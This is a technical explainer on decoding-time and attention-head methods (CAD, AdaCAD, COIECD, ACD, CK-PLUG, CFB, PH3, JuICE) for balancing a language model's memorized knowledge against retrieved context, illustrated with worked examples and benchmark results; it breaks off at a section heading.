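The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the context, and α sets how much it counts. Taking logarithms gives (1 + α) log p₁ − α log p₀. A token's logit differs from its log probability only by a constant that all tokens share, and softmax removes such constants. The rule therefore works directly on the logits z₀ and z₁:

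z_CAD = (1 + α) z₁ − α z₀ = z₁ + α (z₁ − z₀)

The right-hand form shows why CAD amplifies the context. It adds α times the change the context made to the ordinary logits, which further raises tokens the context made more likely and further lowers those it made less likely. If the context changed nothing, CAD has no effect at any value of α. The software appends each chosen token to both prompts so that both runs continue the same answer.

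Suppose a model is fairly sure that Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea. One prompt adds the news report of the 2026 decree, and another adds the article on fisheries, which mentions the port of Bata. With α = 1 and only two candidates in each case, the numbers could look like this:

| Document | Candidate | Logit without | Logit with | CAD logit | Ordinary probability | CAD probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
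| News report | Malabo | 4 | 3 | 2 | 38% | 2% |
| News report | Ciudad de la Paz | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 62% | 98% |
| Fisheries article | Malabo | 4 | 3 | 2 | 82% | 27% |
| Fisheries article | Bata | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 18% | 73% |

With the news report, CAD turns a narrow lead into near certainty. The fisheries article gives no information about the capital, but it still shifts the logits towards Bata. CAD amplifies that shift exactly as it amplifies evidence, which turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

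All the main variants become easier to compare after rewriting the formula with a single weight w on the context's effect:

z = z₀ + w (z₁ − z₀)

A weight w of 0 gives the answer from memory, 1 gives ordinary decoding with the document, and CAD uses 1 + α. In the example, Ciudad de la Paz leads when w is above 0.86, and Malabo leads Bata when w is below 1.6. Ordinary decoding therefore gets both cases right, but CAD with α = 1 (w = 2) wrongly ranks Bata above Malabo. With α = 0.5 (w = 1.5), Malabo leads Bata by only 56% to 44%.

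### How well CAD works

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on models from 2023 and earlier. Their hardest test was NQ-Swap, which consists of Natural Questions passages with swapped names. The 30-billion-parameter model from Meta's first LLaMA generation gave the substitute name 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. On MemoTrap, which asks for a famous saying with the wrong last word, such as "Better late than early", the same model's score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. On both tests, larger models in Meta's OPT family gained more from CAD.

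CAD also improved summaries, where the article is the context and the instruction to summarize is the question. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it raised LLaMA 30B's score from 76.8 to 87.8 on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency. The team used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for conflicts.

On unaltered Natural Questions passages, CAD raised LLaMA 30B's score from 23.8% to 34.0%. It has done less well on models with stronger baselines. The score of the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, and later tests of CAD on other models found much larger losses.

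One cause of these losses is that the ratio p₁/p₀ can be huge for a very unlikely token. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 both with and without the document, while the document raises the probability of a stray word from 0.0001 to 0.01. With α = 1, the correct answer scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the stray word scores 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the stray word ranks higher even though the model is 90% sure of the correct answer.

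In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) give an example of this kind of error. They asked Llama 3 70B how many steps the CN Tower has, with the tower's Wikipedia article in the prompt. With CAD, the model wrote about people who had climbed the tower, including a record time, but never gave the number of steps.

### AdaCAD: a weight that follows the size of the change

Wang and colleagues replaced CAD's fixed α with one that the software calculates anew for every token. It rises with the difference between the predictions with and without the context. They measure this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which builds on entropy. The entropy of a distribution p is

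H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1 when two tokens are equally likely. AdaCAD then sets

α = JSD(p₀, p₁) = H((p₀ + p₁) / 2) − [H(p₀) + H(p₁)] / 2

α is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. For the news report, α is 0.30, and the probability of Ciudad de la Paz rises from 62% to 83%. The fisheries article moved the probabilities less, so α is 0.06, and the probability of Bata rises from 18% to 21%.

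The main experiment covered six question-answering sets. These are the accuracies for the base version of Llama 3 70B:

| Dataset | Ordinary decoding | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 55.7 | 81.3 | 70.1 |
| Natural Questions | 44.1 | 34.1 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA | 90.2 | 54.6 | 88.8 |
| PopQA | 86.1 | 75.2 | 85.7 |
| HotpotQA | 56.1 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| TabMWP (tables) | 66.7 | 48.6 | 67.1 |
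| Average | 66.5 | 55.8 | 68.7 |

Across four base models, AdaCAD averaged 14.2 points more than CAD and 2.4 more than ordinary decoding. For Llama 3 70B, the advantage over ordinary decoding comes entirely from NQ-Swap. Without that dataset, ordinary decoding averages 68.6 and AdaCAD 68.4. AdaCAD here keeps more than half of CAD's gain on conflicts and avoids nearly all of CAD's losses elsewhere.

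Wang and colleagues also built 500 passages that contained the answer Llama 3 70B had already given from memory. On these passages, accuracy was 88.2% with ordinary decoding, 64.0% with CAD and 86.4% with AdaCAD. The largest α within an answer averaged 0.28, compared with 0.45 on NQ-Swap, so AdaCAD adjusts the output considerably even when the passage and memory agree.

In longer answers, the first few tokens are often generic, so the divergence starts low. The team therefore kept α at 0.3 or higher for summaries. On TofuEval, a test of conversation summaries, Llama 3 70B's score for factual consistency rose from 76.7 to 85.1, slightly above CAD's 83.9. The score rose most on topics the conversation covered only briefly, from 61.2 to 75.8.

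Most of these tests used passages that contained the answer, so they provide little evidence about the effect of irrelevant context. The divergence measures only how much a document changed the prediction, so a distracting page that changes it a lot receives a large weight, as does the forged notice that names Bata.

### COIECD: two modes of decoding

Contextual information-entropy constraint decoding (COIECD) tries to detect conflicts and apply CAD only to them. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, start from the idea that a text in line with the model's memory should contain few surprises for it. They compare each token's surprise with the context, −log p₁(y), with H(p₀), the entropy without it:

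s(y) = softmax( −log p₁(y) − H(p₀) )

Tokens with s(y) between a lower and an upper bound count as non-conflicting. A setting λ between 0 and 1 fixes both bounds:

- The upper bound is λ times the largest s in the vocabulary.
- The lower bound is 1/λ times the smallest s. It applies only if more than one token falls below it.

The two kinds of token then receive different scores:

log p₀(y) + α [log p₁(y) − log p₀(y)], if y is non-conflicting

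log p₁(y) + α [log p₁(y) − log p₀(y)], if y is conflicting

The single weight w is α for non-conflicting tokens and 1 + α for conflicting ones. Yuan and colleagues recommend α = 1 and λ = 0.25, which means ordinary decoding for non-conflicting tokens and CAD for conflicting ones.

The test for conflict can be simplified because H(p₀) is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax, leaving s(y) proportional to 1/p₁(y). A token falls below the lower bound when its probability with the context is more than λ times that of the top token. With λ = 0.25, COIECD applies CAD to the leading candidates when at least two of them have probabilities within a factor of four of each other. If one token is far ahead, it uses ordinary decoding. Removing the lower bound took away most of the benefit, while removing the upper bound, which affects only the least likely tokens, hardly changed the results.

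If the candidates in the example are the top two in a large vocabulary, COIECD handles both documents well. After the news report, their probabilities are 62% and 38%, close enough that COIECD applies CAD, which raises Ciudad de la Paz to 98%. After the fisheries article, Malabo has 82% and Bata 18%, so COIECD uses ordinary decoding and Malabo remains the most likely answer. But if Bata had started at just 21%, COIECD would have applied CAD, which would have raised Bata to about 79%.

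The rule also misses conflicts in which the model still clearly favors its memorized answer with the document in context, which is when a contract assistant most needs correction. This may be why Wang and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.5 points for COIECD on NQ-Swap with Llama 3 70B, against 25.6 for CAD.

Yuan and colleagues' own results are more favourable. They divided Natural Questions according to whether the passage agreed with the model's memory, and measured how often Llama 2 13B gave exactly the right answer:

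| Passage | Ordinary decoding | CAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with memory | 38.5 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| Agrees with memory | 73.1 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| All | 46.5 | 46.8 | 47.4 |

COIECD's overall gain is under one point. With FLAN-T5 3B it gained 2.8 points, while CAD lowered that model's score by 7.1. With passages from a real search system, on questions the model could not answer from memory, COIECD scored 16.84 and ordinary decoding 16.80. After unhelpful passages were filtered out, the scores were 35.8 and 34.9. So COIECD mostly avoids CAD's harm, but it helps little when the search returns poor passages.

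### ACD: protection against noise by resisting updates

Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) has robustness as its goal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, start from the answer without the document and add only part of the document's effect:

z_ACD = z₀ + w (z₁ − z₀)

w = H(p₀) / [H(p₀) + H(p₁)]

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, so ACD never shifts the output further towards the context than ordinary decoding does. If a document makes the model more certain, H(p₁) is small and w is close to 1. If it makes the model less certain, w is close to 0 and the answer stays close to what the model would give from memory. The reasoning is that useful documents usually reduce uncertainty and useless ones often increase it.

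For the fisheries article, the entropies are 0.130 without the document and 0.685 with it, so

w = 0.130 / (0.130 + 0.685) = 0.16

Malabo gets about 97% of the probability, compared with 82% under ordinary decoding. For the news report, the entropies are 0.275 and 0.956, so w is 0.22. Malabo then gets about 90%, and the model gives the outdated answer. The model was nearly certain without the report and became unsure with it, and the formula treats that uncertainty as a sign of a bad document.

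The four methods compare as follows on the two prompts:

| Method | Weight, news report | Ciudad de la Paz | Weight, fisheries article | Bata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 | 62% | 1 | 18% |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | 98% | 2 | 73% |
| AdaCAD | 1.30 | 83% | 1.06 | 21% |
| COIECD, α = 1, λ = 0.25 | 2 | 98% | 1 | 18% |
| ACD | 0.22 | 10% | 0.16 | 3% |

ACD does accept an update when the document leaves little doubt. In the first section's example, the model gave Malabo 88% without the report and Ciudad de la Paz 95% with it. The weight is then 0.66, so ACD gives Ciudad de la Paz 78%. It resists documents that contradict a confident memory without fully replacing it.

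Kim and colleagues tested ACD with the top passage from a search of Wikipedia. They separated gold passages from all others, which they call noisy and which can be irrelevant or misleading. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer in these percentages of cases:

| Method | TriviaQA, gold | TriviaQA, noisy | Natural Questions, gold | Natural Questions, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 86.9 | 36.0 | 63.1 | 14.4 |
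| CAD | 72.5 | 27.3 | 58.4 | 10.6 |
| ACD | 89.2 | 43.8 | 62.0 | 18.7 |

On TriviaQA as a whole, adding a retrieved passage slightly lowered the model's accuracy under ordinary decoding, from 61.7% to 61.3%. With ACD, accuracy with the passage rose to 66.3%. Unlike the CAD results on NQ-Swap, these results use the kind of retrieval a RAG system performs, and they show a clear benefit from limiting the passage's influence.

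The team also checked whether the weight tracks passage quality by comparing noisy passages for questions Llama 2 7B could answer from memory with gold passages for questions it could not. Given one case of each kind, the weight at the first token was higher for the gold passage 73–80% of the time, depending on the dataset. This comparison leaves out the hardest case, a correct passage that contradicts a confident memory, for which the worked example predicts a low weight.

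A separate test on NQ-Swap did include contradictions. ACD followed the substitute names about as often as ordinary decoding, so it resisted updates less than in the worked example. This may be because Natural Questions passages are long enough to make the model fairly certain of the new answer. In CUB, ACD's scores on short CounterFact conflicts are very low.

### CK-PLUG: a dial between memory and context

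The methods so far each aim either at more faithfulness or at more robustness. CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), lets the developer choose the direction with one setting. It intervenes only when the context lowers the model's confidence, which it measures as

confidence gain = H(p₀) − H(p₁)

If the gain is zero or more, the software uses ordinary decoding. If it is negative, it scores the tokens by

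α log p₀(y) + (1 − α) [log p₁(y) − log p₀(y)]

The first term is the prediction from memory, and the second is the effect of the context. Only memory counts at α = 1, and only the context's effect counts at α = 0. At α = 0.5, the log p₀ terms cancel, leaving half of log p₁. This ranks the tokens in the same order as ordinary decoding, so this setting should change little when the decoder always picks the top token.

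CK-PLUG also limits the choice to the top-ranked tokens on either measure. This excludes most stray tokens, though a token can still qualify because of the context's effect alone.

The main experiment used passages with false answers, so a higher share of memory answers means less faithfulness. The memorization ratio is the one defined in the first section. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the results in percent were:

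| Setting | Context's answer | Memory answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 43.9 | 34.1 | 43.5 |
| α = 0 | 63.5 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 44.7 | 32.5 | 42.1 |
| α = 1 | 22.5 | 57.6 | 71.9 |

Changing α can shift the model toward either the context or its parametric memory, and α = 0.5 stays close to ordinary decoding, as expected from the algebra. Even at α = 1, the model gives the context's answer in more than a fifth of cases. One reason is that the method doesn't adjust a token whenever the document made the model more confident, so the influence of a persuasive false passage can go uncorrected.

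CK-PLUG does not distinguish conflicts from noise. Both documents in the worked example lower the model's confidence, so CK-PLUG intervenes in both cases. At α = 0, Ciudad de la Paz gets 97%, but Bata gets 92%, which is worse than under CAD. Adjusting α therefore suits a developer who knows in advance whether to trust the documents or the model's memory more, since CK-PLUG does not determine this for each document.

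An automatic mode tries to do so by setting

α = H(p₁) / [H(p₀) + H(p₁)]

This is 1 minus ACD's weight, so the automatic mode has much the same bias. Malabo keeps 82% after the news report and 95% after the fisheries article. The automatic mode brought small gains on ordinary retrieval tasks. Llama 3 8B rose from 45.2 to 46.5 on Natural Questions and from 43.1 to 46.7 on HotpotQA, but fell from 86.4 to 86.1 on the fact-checking set FEVER.

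### Boosting words from the source

Context-Fidelity Boosting (CFB), from April 2026, adds a bonus to tokens that occur in the document. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, adapted the idea from watermarking, in which software slightly favours certain tokens so that a detector can later recognize the text as machine-written. If V is the set of tokens in the document, the new logit is

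z(y) = z₁(y) + b(y), if y is in V; otherwise z(y) = z₁(y)

They tried three ways of setting the bonus b:

- **Static:** every token in V gets the same fixed bonus.
- **Context-aware:** the bonus grows with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document, calculated once for each prompt.
- **Token-aware:** the context-aware bonus varies between tokens. Those that receive more attention at the current step, or are closer in meaning to the rest of the document, get more of it.

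The static version does not need a run without the document, but a word's presence in the document is poor evidence that the document supports it as the answer. A report that the capital has moved from Malabo to Ciudad de la Paz contains both names, so a fixed bonus raises both equally and leaves the choice between them unchanged. If the fisheries article mentions Bata but not Malabo, a bonus of 2 would raise Bata's probability from 18% to 62%.

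CFB did best where the document agreed with memory or where the task was to summarize it. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Method | Passages that agree with memory, accuracy | NQ-Swap, accuracy | XSum news summaries, FactKB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 66.8 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| AdaCAD | 48.4 | 86.5 | 42.8 |
| Static CFB | 73.1 | 34.9 | 66.3 |
| Context-aware CFB | 73.1 | 34.9 | 66.9 |
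| Token-aware CFB | 73.4 | 32.4 | 55.3 |

The static and context-aware versions perform nearly identically, so the extra calculation achieved little here. Three annotators rated each method's outputs on 200 examples. For faithfulness, they gave token-aware CFB 4.31 out of 5, AdaCAD 4.03 and CAD 3.82. However, CFB is clearly the wrong choice when the context directly contradicts the model's parametric memory.

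The main comparison omits ordinary decoding, so it does not show whether CFB improves on it. The results also conflict with earlier work. Wang and colleagues found that CAD outperformed AdaCAD on NQ-Swap, but in this comparison AdaCAD scored higher. COIECD scored 6.3% on NQ-Swap in Zhang and colleagues' test and 51.2% in Wang and colleagues' test, which used the base version of the same model. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the most likely tokens instead of always picking the top one, which may explain part of the gap.

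New variants of contrastive decoding kept appearing in 2026, including *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* and *Two Views, Two Strengths*.

### Choosing the settings

Developers have to tune these methods on examples, and the choice of examples can lead to settings that don't serve the method's purpose. When Hagström and colleagues tuned COIECD for the highest average BCU, they ended up with settings that ignored the context.

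Under COIECD's formulas, that can happen when λ = 1 and α = 0. With λ = 1, no token falls outside the bounds, so every token gets the non-conflicting score, log p₀ + α (log p₁ − log p₀). When α is also 0, this score reduces to log p₀, the model's prediction without the document. The team's search ranges included both values.

A model that ignores the context gets a perfect score on irrelevant items and a good score on gold items if it already knows the facts. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct completes 94.5% of the CounterFact facts correctly from memory. If it never used the context, it would score about 94.5 on gold items, 0 on conflicting ones and 100 on irrelevant ones, an average of 64.8. Its actual average with ordinary decoding is 65.6, so the average barely distinguishes a model that uses the context from one that ignores it.

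The team then tuned on gold passages instead, separately for each model. This prevents the collapse, but it never rewards a model for ignoring a passage. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the tuned method had the same BCU scores as ordinary decoding on every dataset and type of context. Settings of α = 1 and λ = 1 would produce that result, since they turn COIECD into ordinary decoding.

For CAD, Shi and colleagues' α = 1 suits data in which every passage contradicts the model's memory. When Wang and colleagues tuned α separately for five other datasets with Llama 3 8B, the best values were 0.25 and 0.5. Even with those values, CAD averaged 59.2%, compared with 62.6% for AdaCAD and 62.9% for ordinary decoding. A search over α should therefore include 0, which is the same as ordinary decoding.

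Setting a minimum score for each kind of context is safer than maximizing one average. For a contract assistant, that could mean choosing the setting that scores best on conflicting leases, among those that lose no more than a point on leases that agree with the model's memory. A general assistant tuned for irrelevant pages needs a similar limit on how much its score drops on relevant ones.

Kim and colleagues note a further problem with chat models as a limitation of their tests, which used base models. A chat model may begin with "According to the given context" when it has a document, and with the answer itself when it doesn't. The two sets of logits then differ because of phrasing, and the formula amplifies or suppresses that difference instead of the document's effect on the answer. Asking for only the answer in both prompts, or starting both responses with the same words, should reduce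 the mismatch. Developers should compare the first few tokens of both runs before trusting any weight calculated from them. They should also allow for roughly twice the computation per answer.

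## Switching off or rescaling attention heads

Contrastive decoding adjusts a model's scores after the model has computed them. The methods in this section intervene earlier, inside the attention layers. They build on the finding that a small number of attention heads strongly influence whether the model gives the document's answer or the memorized one. A developer who can identify those heads and has access to the model's internals can switch them off or change their strength without training the model.

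### Heads that favour one answer

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models the same kind of false statements about capitals that Fouilhé and colleagues later reused. To measure what each head contributed, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick used head attribution, which applies the model's final matrix to the output of a single head, much as the logit lens applies it to the whole residual stream. Let o be the head's output at the last token, and let u_C and u_M be the parts of the matrix that produce the logits of the context's answer and the memory answer. Leaving aside normalization, the head's direct contribution to the gap between the two logits is

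d = (u_C − u_M) · o

A head with a positive d favours the context, and one with a negative d favours memory. Using 200 examples, the researchers chose head 7 in layer 15 as the memory head and head 14 in layer 19 as the context head. They then multiplied each head's output by a factor α. Setting α to 0 switches a head off, a value above 1 strengthens it, and a negative value reverses its effect. With α = −0.7, a memory head that had contributed −2 to the gap would contribute +1.4. Applying α = −0.7 to the memory head alone changed 86% of the memorized answers to the context's answer.

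*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) found a similar concentration in GPT-2 small, where two heads accounted for almost 70% of the total contribution against the context's answer. These heads did not appear to retrieve the memorized fact. Like the other highly active heads, they attended to the false answer in the prompt, and earlier research had linked them to suppressing copied words. A head can therefore favour the memorized answer just by making the copied one less likely. According to the summary in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), strengthening heads that favoured the true answer, at specific positions in the prompt, raised the share of true answers to about 50% in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

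### PH3: scoring heads by path patching

The best-known method that uses such heads is PH3, short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing". In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) first looked for where in the model the conflict arises. In GPT-2 XL, attention extracted the answer mainly in the second half of the model's 48 layers. Blocking the last token's attention to the false capital made the memory answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the context made the memory answer less likely.

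They then tried to separate each head's effect from the effects of the others. Head attribution measures only what a head writes directly into the final scores, and gradient-based importance scores mix in the influence of other heads. Path patching instead changes one head's output while holding all the other heads still. PH3 works as follows:

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly from memory, and put a sentence with a different answer before each one.
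2. Run the model on each prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Make a corrupted copy of the prompt in which a placeholder replaces the false answer. Run the model on it and save every head's output again.
4. Run the original prompt once more. Fix every head at its output from step 2, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 3. Record how the answer changes, and repeat for every head.
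5. Rank the heads by their average effect and set the output of the worst ones to zero whenever the model runs.

Let D be the model's score for the context's answer minus its score for the memory answer. A head's context score is

S = D(original run) − D(run with one head replaced)

Suppose the context says that the capital of Equatorial Guinea is Ciudad de la Paz and the model remembers Malabo. The probabilities could look like this:

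| Run | Ciudad de la Paz | Malabo | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |
| Head A replaced | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Head B replaced | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

Without the information about Ciudad de la Paz, head A stops supporting that answer, so it is a context head. Replacing head B makes the context's answer more likely, so head B had been lowering its probability. PH3 +context makes the model more faithful to the context by removing the heads with the most negative scores, such as head B. These are mainly memory heads.

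The opposite mode, PH3 +memory, removes context heads to make the model keep its memorized answer. It scores heads using a different corrupted prompt, which replaces the country's name with the placeholder and keeps the false capital. Without the name, the model cannot look up the memorized capital, so the replacement reveals which heads depend on that lookup.

Jin and colleagues chose how many heads to remove by testing rates from 1% to 15% on 200 examples. For simple conflicts, removing 5% usually worked well, which is 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL.

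### What PH3 achieved

On the questions about capitals, PH3 +memory raised the average share of memory answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. PH3 +context raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B, are all long out of date.

Jin and colleagues selected heads only on capitals and then tested them on other facts. They also had ChatGPT's model rewrite the one-sentence contexts about capitals as longer documents. For Llama 2 7B, the results in percent were:

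| Test | Memory answers, unmodified | Memory answers, PH3 +memory | Context answers, unmodified | Context answers, PH3 +context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| Capitals, longer documents | 95.5 | 98.0 | 4.0 | 73.4 |
| Official languages | 18.8 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 99.9 |
| Countries of cities | 52.9 | 76.9 | 46.8 | 94.7 |
| Continents of countries | 30.9 | 90.5 | 69.1 | 99.4 |

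The heads transferred well here, and the gain on longer documents is especially useful because instructing the model to use the context did not help on those documents (2.2% of answers followed the context).

In other models, removing heads damaged the ability to answer at all. On the continents test, PH3 +memory cut Llama 2 13B's context answers from 93.3% to 45.4%, but its memory answers rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%. The remaining 43% matched neither the context nor the memory answer. On the same test, PH3 +context even lowered OPT-1.3B's share of context answers, from 80.8% to 44.1%, and more than half of its answers then matched neither. Developers should therefore count answers that match neither separately.

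The test closest to RAG used 1,000 Natural Questions items with five retrieved passages each, at least one of them relevant. PH3 +context raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B, an average gain of 4.8 points. The paper reports 6.2, which matches the results for PH3 combined with an instruction to use the context. The instruction alone added 2.4 points. Removing 3% of the heads worked better on these passages than removing 5%, the best rate for simple conflicts.

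In a further experiment, the prompt stated both the true capital and a false one, and GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time. The model no longer extracted this answer from memory but copied it from the prompt. This complicates the idea of a memory head, because heads that copy from the context were contributing to the answer that agreed with memory.

### Labels that change with the dataset

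PH3 depends on its head labels remaining valid outside the prompts that produced them. CUB is a good test of this because Hagström and colleagues identified heads on CounterFact's short factual sentences, then tuned the selection on each dataset. Each setting specified how many top-ranked heads to consider and whether to remove context heads, memory heads or both. Some settings excluded heads that appeared in both rankings.

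If the labels were stable, the best way to raise context use would always be to remove memory heads. For five of the six models tested with PH3, the chosen settings for PH3 +context removed these heads:

| Model | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Memory | Memory | **Context** |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Memory | Memory | **Context** |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Memory | **Context** | **Context** |
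| Qwen2.5 7B | Memory | **Context** | Memory |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Memory | **Context** | **Context** |

For the sixth model, GPT-2 XL, the setting on CounterFact removed both kinds of heads. The labels came from CounterFact and worked as expected there. On the two more realistic datasets, the chosen setting removed context heads in seven of the ten cases.

The reversal is clearest in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The tuned settings switched off the same six memory heads both to raise context use on Natural Questions and to raise memory use on DRUID. To raise context use on DRUID, the tuned setting switched off ten context heads, including five of the six switched off to raise memory use on Natural Questions.

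The reversal does not prove that these heads have the opposite function on DRUID. CounterFact rewards copying a word from the context, whereas DRUID requires inferring a verdict from the evidence. The model probably also abstained more often, which raises the score on most of DRUID's conflicting items. Qwen2.5 1.5B's BCU rose from 11.6 to 40.4 on those items but fell from 84.7 to 63.8 on gold ones. On Natural Questions, the settings that removed context heads slightly lowered BCU on relevant passages in all three models, so the tuned setting may just be the least harmful one.

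The labels may also be imprecise because each one may cover several heads. The head numbers that Hagström and colleagues list for Qwen2.5 run from 0 to 1 in the 1.5-billion-parameter models and from 0 to 3 in the 7-billion-parameter ones. These models have 12 and 28 heads per layer, arranged in 2 and 4 groups that share some computation, so each listed "head" appears to have been a group of six or seven. If so, switching one off would have removed several heads that may have had different functions. Anyone who applies PH3 to a recent model should check which unit the software removes.

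### One head can support both answers

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested the labels more directly by keeping the facts the same and changing only the form of the context. One version stated a false capital in a single sentence. Another supported the false claim with a fluent paragraph, which said, for example, that Beijing attracted visitors as the heart of France.

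In Google's Gemma, they found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer after a single sentence, and then removed the same heads with the longer passage:

| Head (layer, number) | Change with one sentence | Change with a fluent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

All four are memory heads in the first test by Jin and colleagues' definition, although Li, Chen and Tong call them context heads. When the passage is included, two of them support the context's answer. Removing head 3 in layer 9 to make the model more faithful to longer documents would make it less faithful to them.

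A second problem is that switching off more heads can weaken the effect. With fluent false passages, Gemma gave the memory answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the single most effective head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the best ten raised it to only 0.14, even though each of the ten had helped when switched off alone.

Path patching scores each head while freezing all the others, so it cannot detect how a head's role changes when other heads are removed. When PH3 removes heads, later heads receive different input and can change what they do. Li, Chen and Tong illustrate this with a small theoretical model that has two layers with one head each. The first head marks the word that followed an earlier mention of the question's key term. The second uses that mark to copy the word, but it can also recall a stored fact. While copying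 is stronger than recall, both look like context heads. If the first head is removed, the second can no longer copy and starts to recall the fact. A method that selects both heads for removal in advance therefore also removes the memory answer it was meant to restore.

### JuICE: measure first, then intervene

Li, Chen and Tong designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to address both problems. It can favour either context or parametric memory, and it selects heads for the chosen source using as few as four examples, each with several kinds of context. It strengthens and weakens every head separately and records how the probability of the wanted answer changes. It discards any head that does harm with any kind of context, then keeps the 5 or 10 best remaining heads to strengthen and the same number to weaken.

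To answer a question, the model then runs twice. The first run is unmodified, and the software saves the output of each chosen head. In the second run, it adds a multiple of that saved output to whatever the head now produces:

new output = current output + β · saved output

The multiplier β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. The developer chooses both values on validation data.

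If a head behaves the same in both runs, JuICE with β = −1 cancels its output, as switching it off would. The two methods differ when the head's role changes between runs. For example, a head might add 2 to the context answer's logit in the first run, then add 1 to the memory answer's logit in the second, after the software has modified earlier heads. Switching the head off would remove that new support for memory. JuICE keeps it and subtracts 2 from the context answer's logit, which shifts the gap by 3 points towards memory.

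The main test gave six base models, which had no chat training, false statements about capitals, sports, authors, companies and languages. It counted correct real-world answers, so it measured robustness against misleading context. These are the average percentages for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | No context | One false sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
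| Instruction to use memory | 78.7 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
| PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| JuICE heads, single run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

With the fluent passage, the instruction failed almost completely, but JuICE's accuracy did not change. JuICE kept most of its advantage over PH3 in the last column with a single run, so for this model, choosing and scaling the heads better mattered more than the second run. In Gemma, though, the second run added about 21 points. The heads were selected using only questions about capitals, but they also worked on questions about athletes and companies. With randomly chosen paraphrases of the prompts, Llama 3's accuracy under JuICE fell to about 71% for both kinds of false context, still far above the unmodified model's 2%.

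JuICE was less convincing at making models follow the context. Llama 3's average over five tests rose from 43.4% to 66.8%, ahead of 51.2% for CAD, but over half of that lead came from a test of altered proverb endings, the same task that had supplied the heads. NQ-Swap, whose altered Wikipedia passages are closer to retrieved documents, gives a different ranking:

| Model | Unmodified | CAD | PH3 | JuICE |
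|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 38.7 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.5 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 17.1 | 41.0 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 | 24.8 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 10.4 | 37.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |

CAD scored 11 to 24 points higher than JuICE on the last three models. On Llama 3, instructing the model to use the context scored 33.4%, within two points of JuICE, and required almost no extra compute.

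Like CK-PLUG with a fixed setting, PH3 and JuICE favor either context or memory on every prompt, whichever was chosen in advance, so they cannot distinguish the genuine news report from the forged notice. Li, Chen and Tong also leave partly relevant documents to future work, although these are common in search results.

### Reweighting neurons

*IRCAN* (2024) works on neurons, the individual units in each layer's feed-forward network, instead of heads. It identifies neurons that are important for processing the context and increases their weight to make the model more faithful to it. This improved results on sentence completion and multiple-choice questions with knowledge conflicts. *IRCAN* also reports that the models kept their abilities on six general benchmarks, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning, whereas Jin and colleagues did not explore how pruning affects other abilities.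 The paper does not test the method on RAG or long contexts, so it is unclear whether the selected neurons would remain the right ones for retrieved pages.

### Using these methods on a newer model

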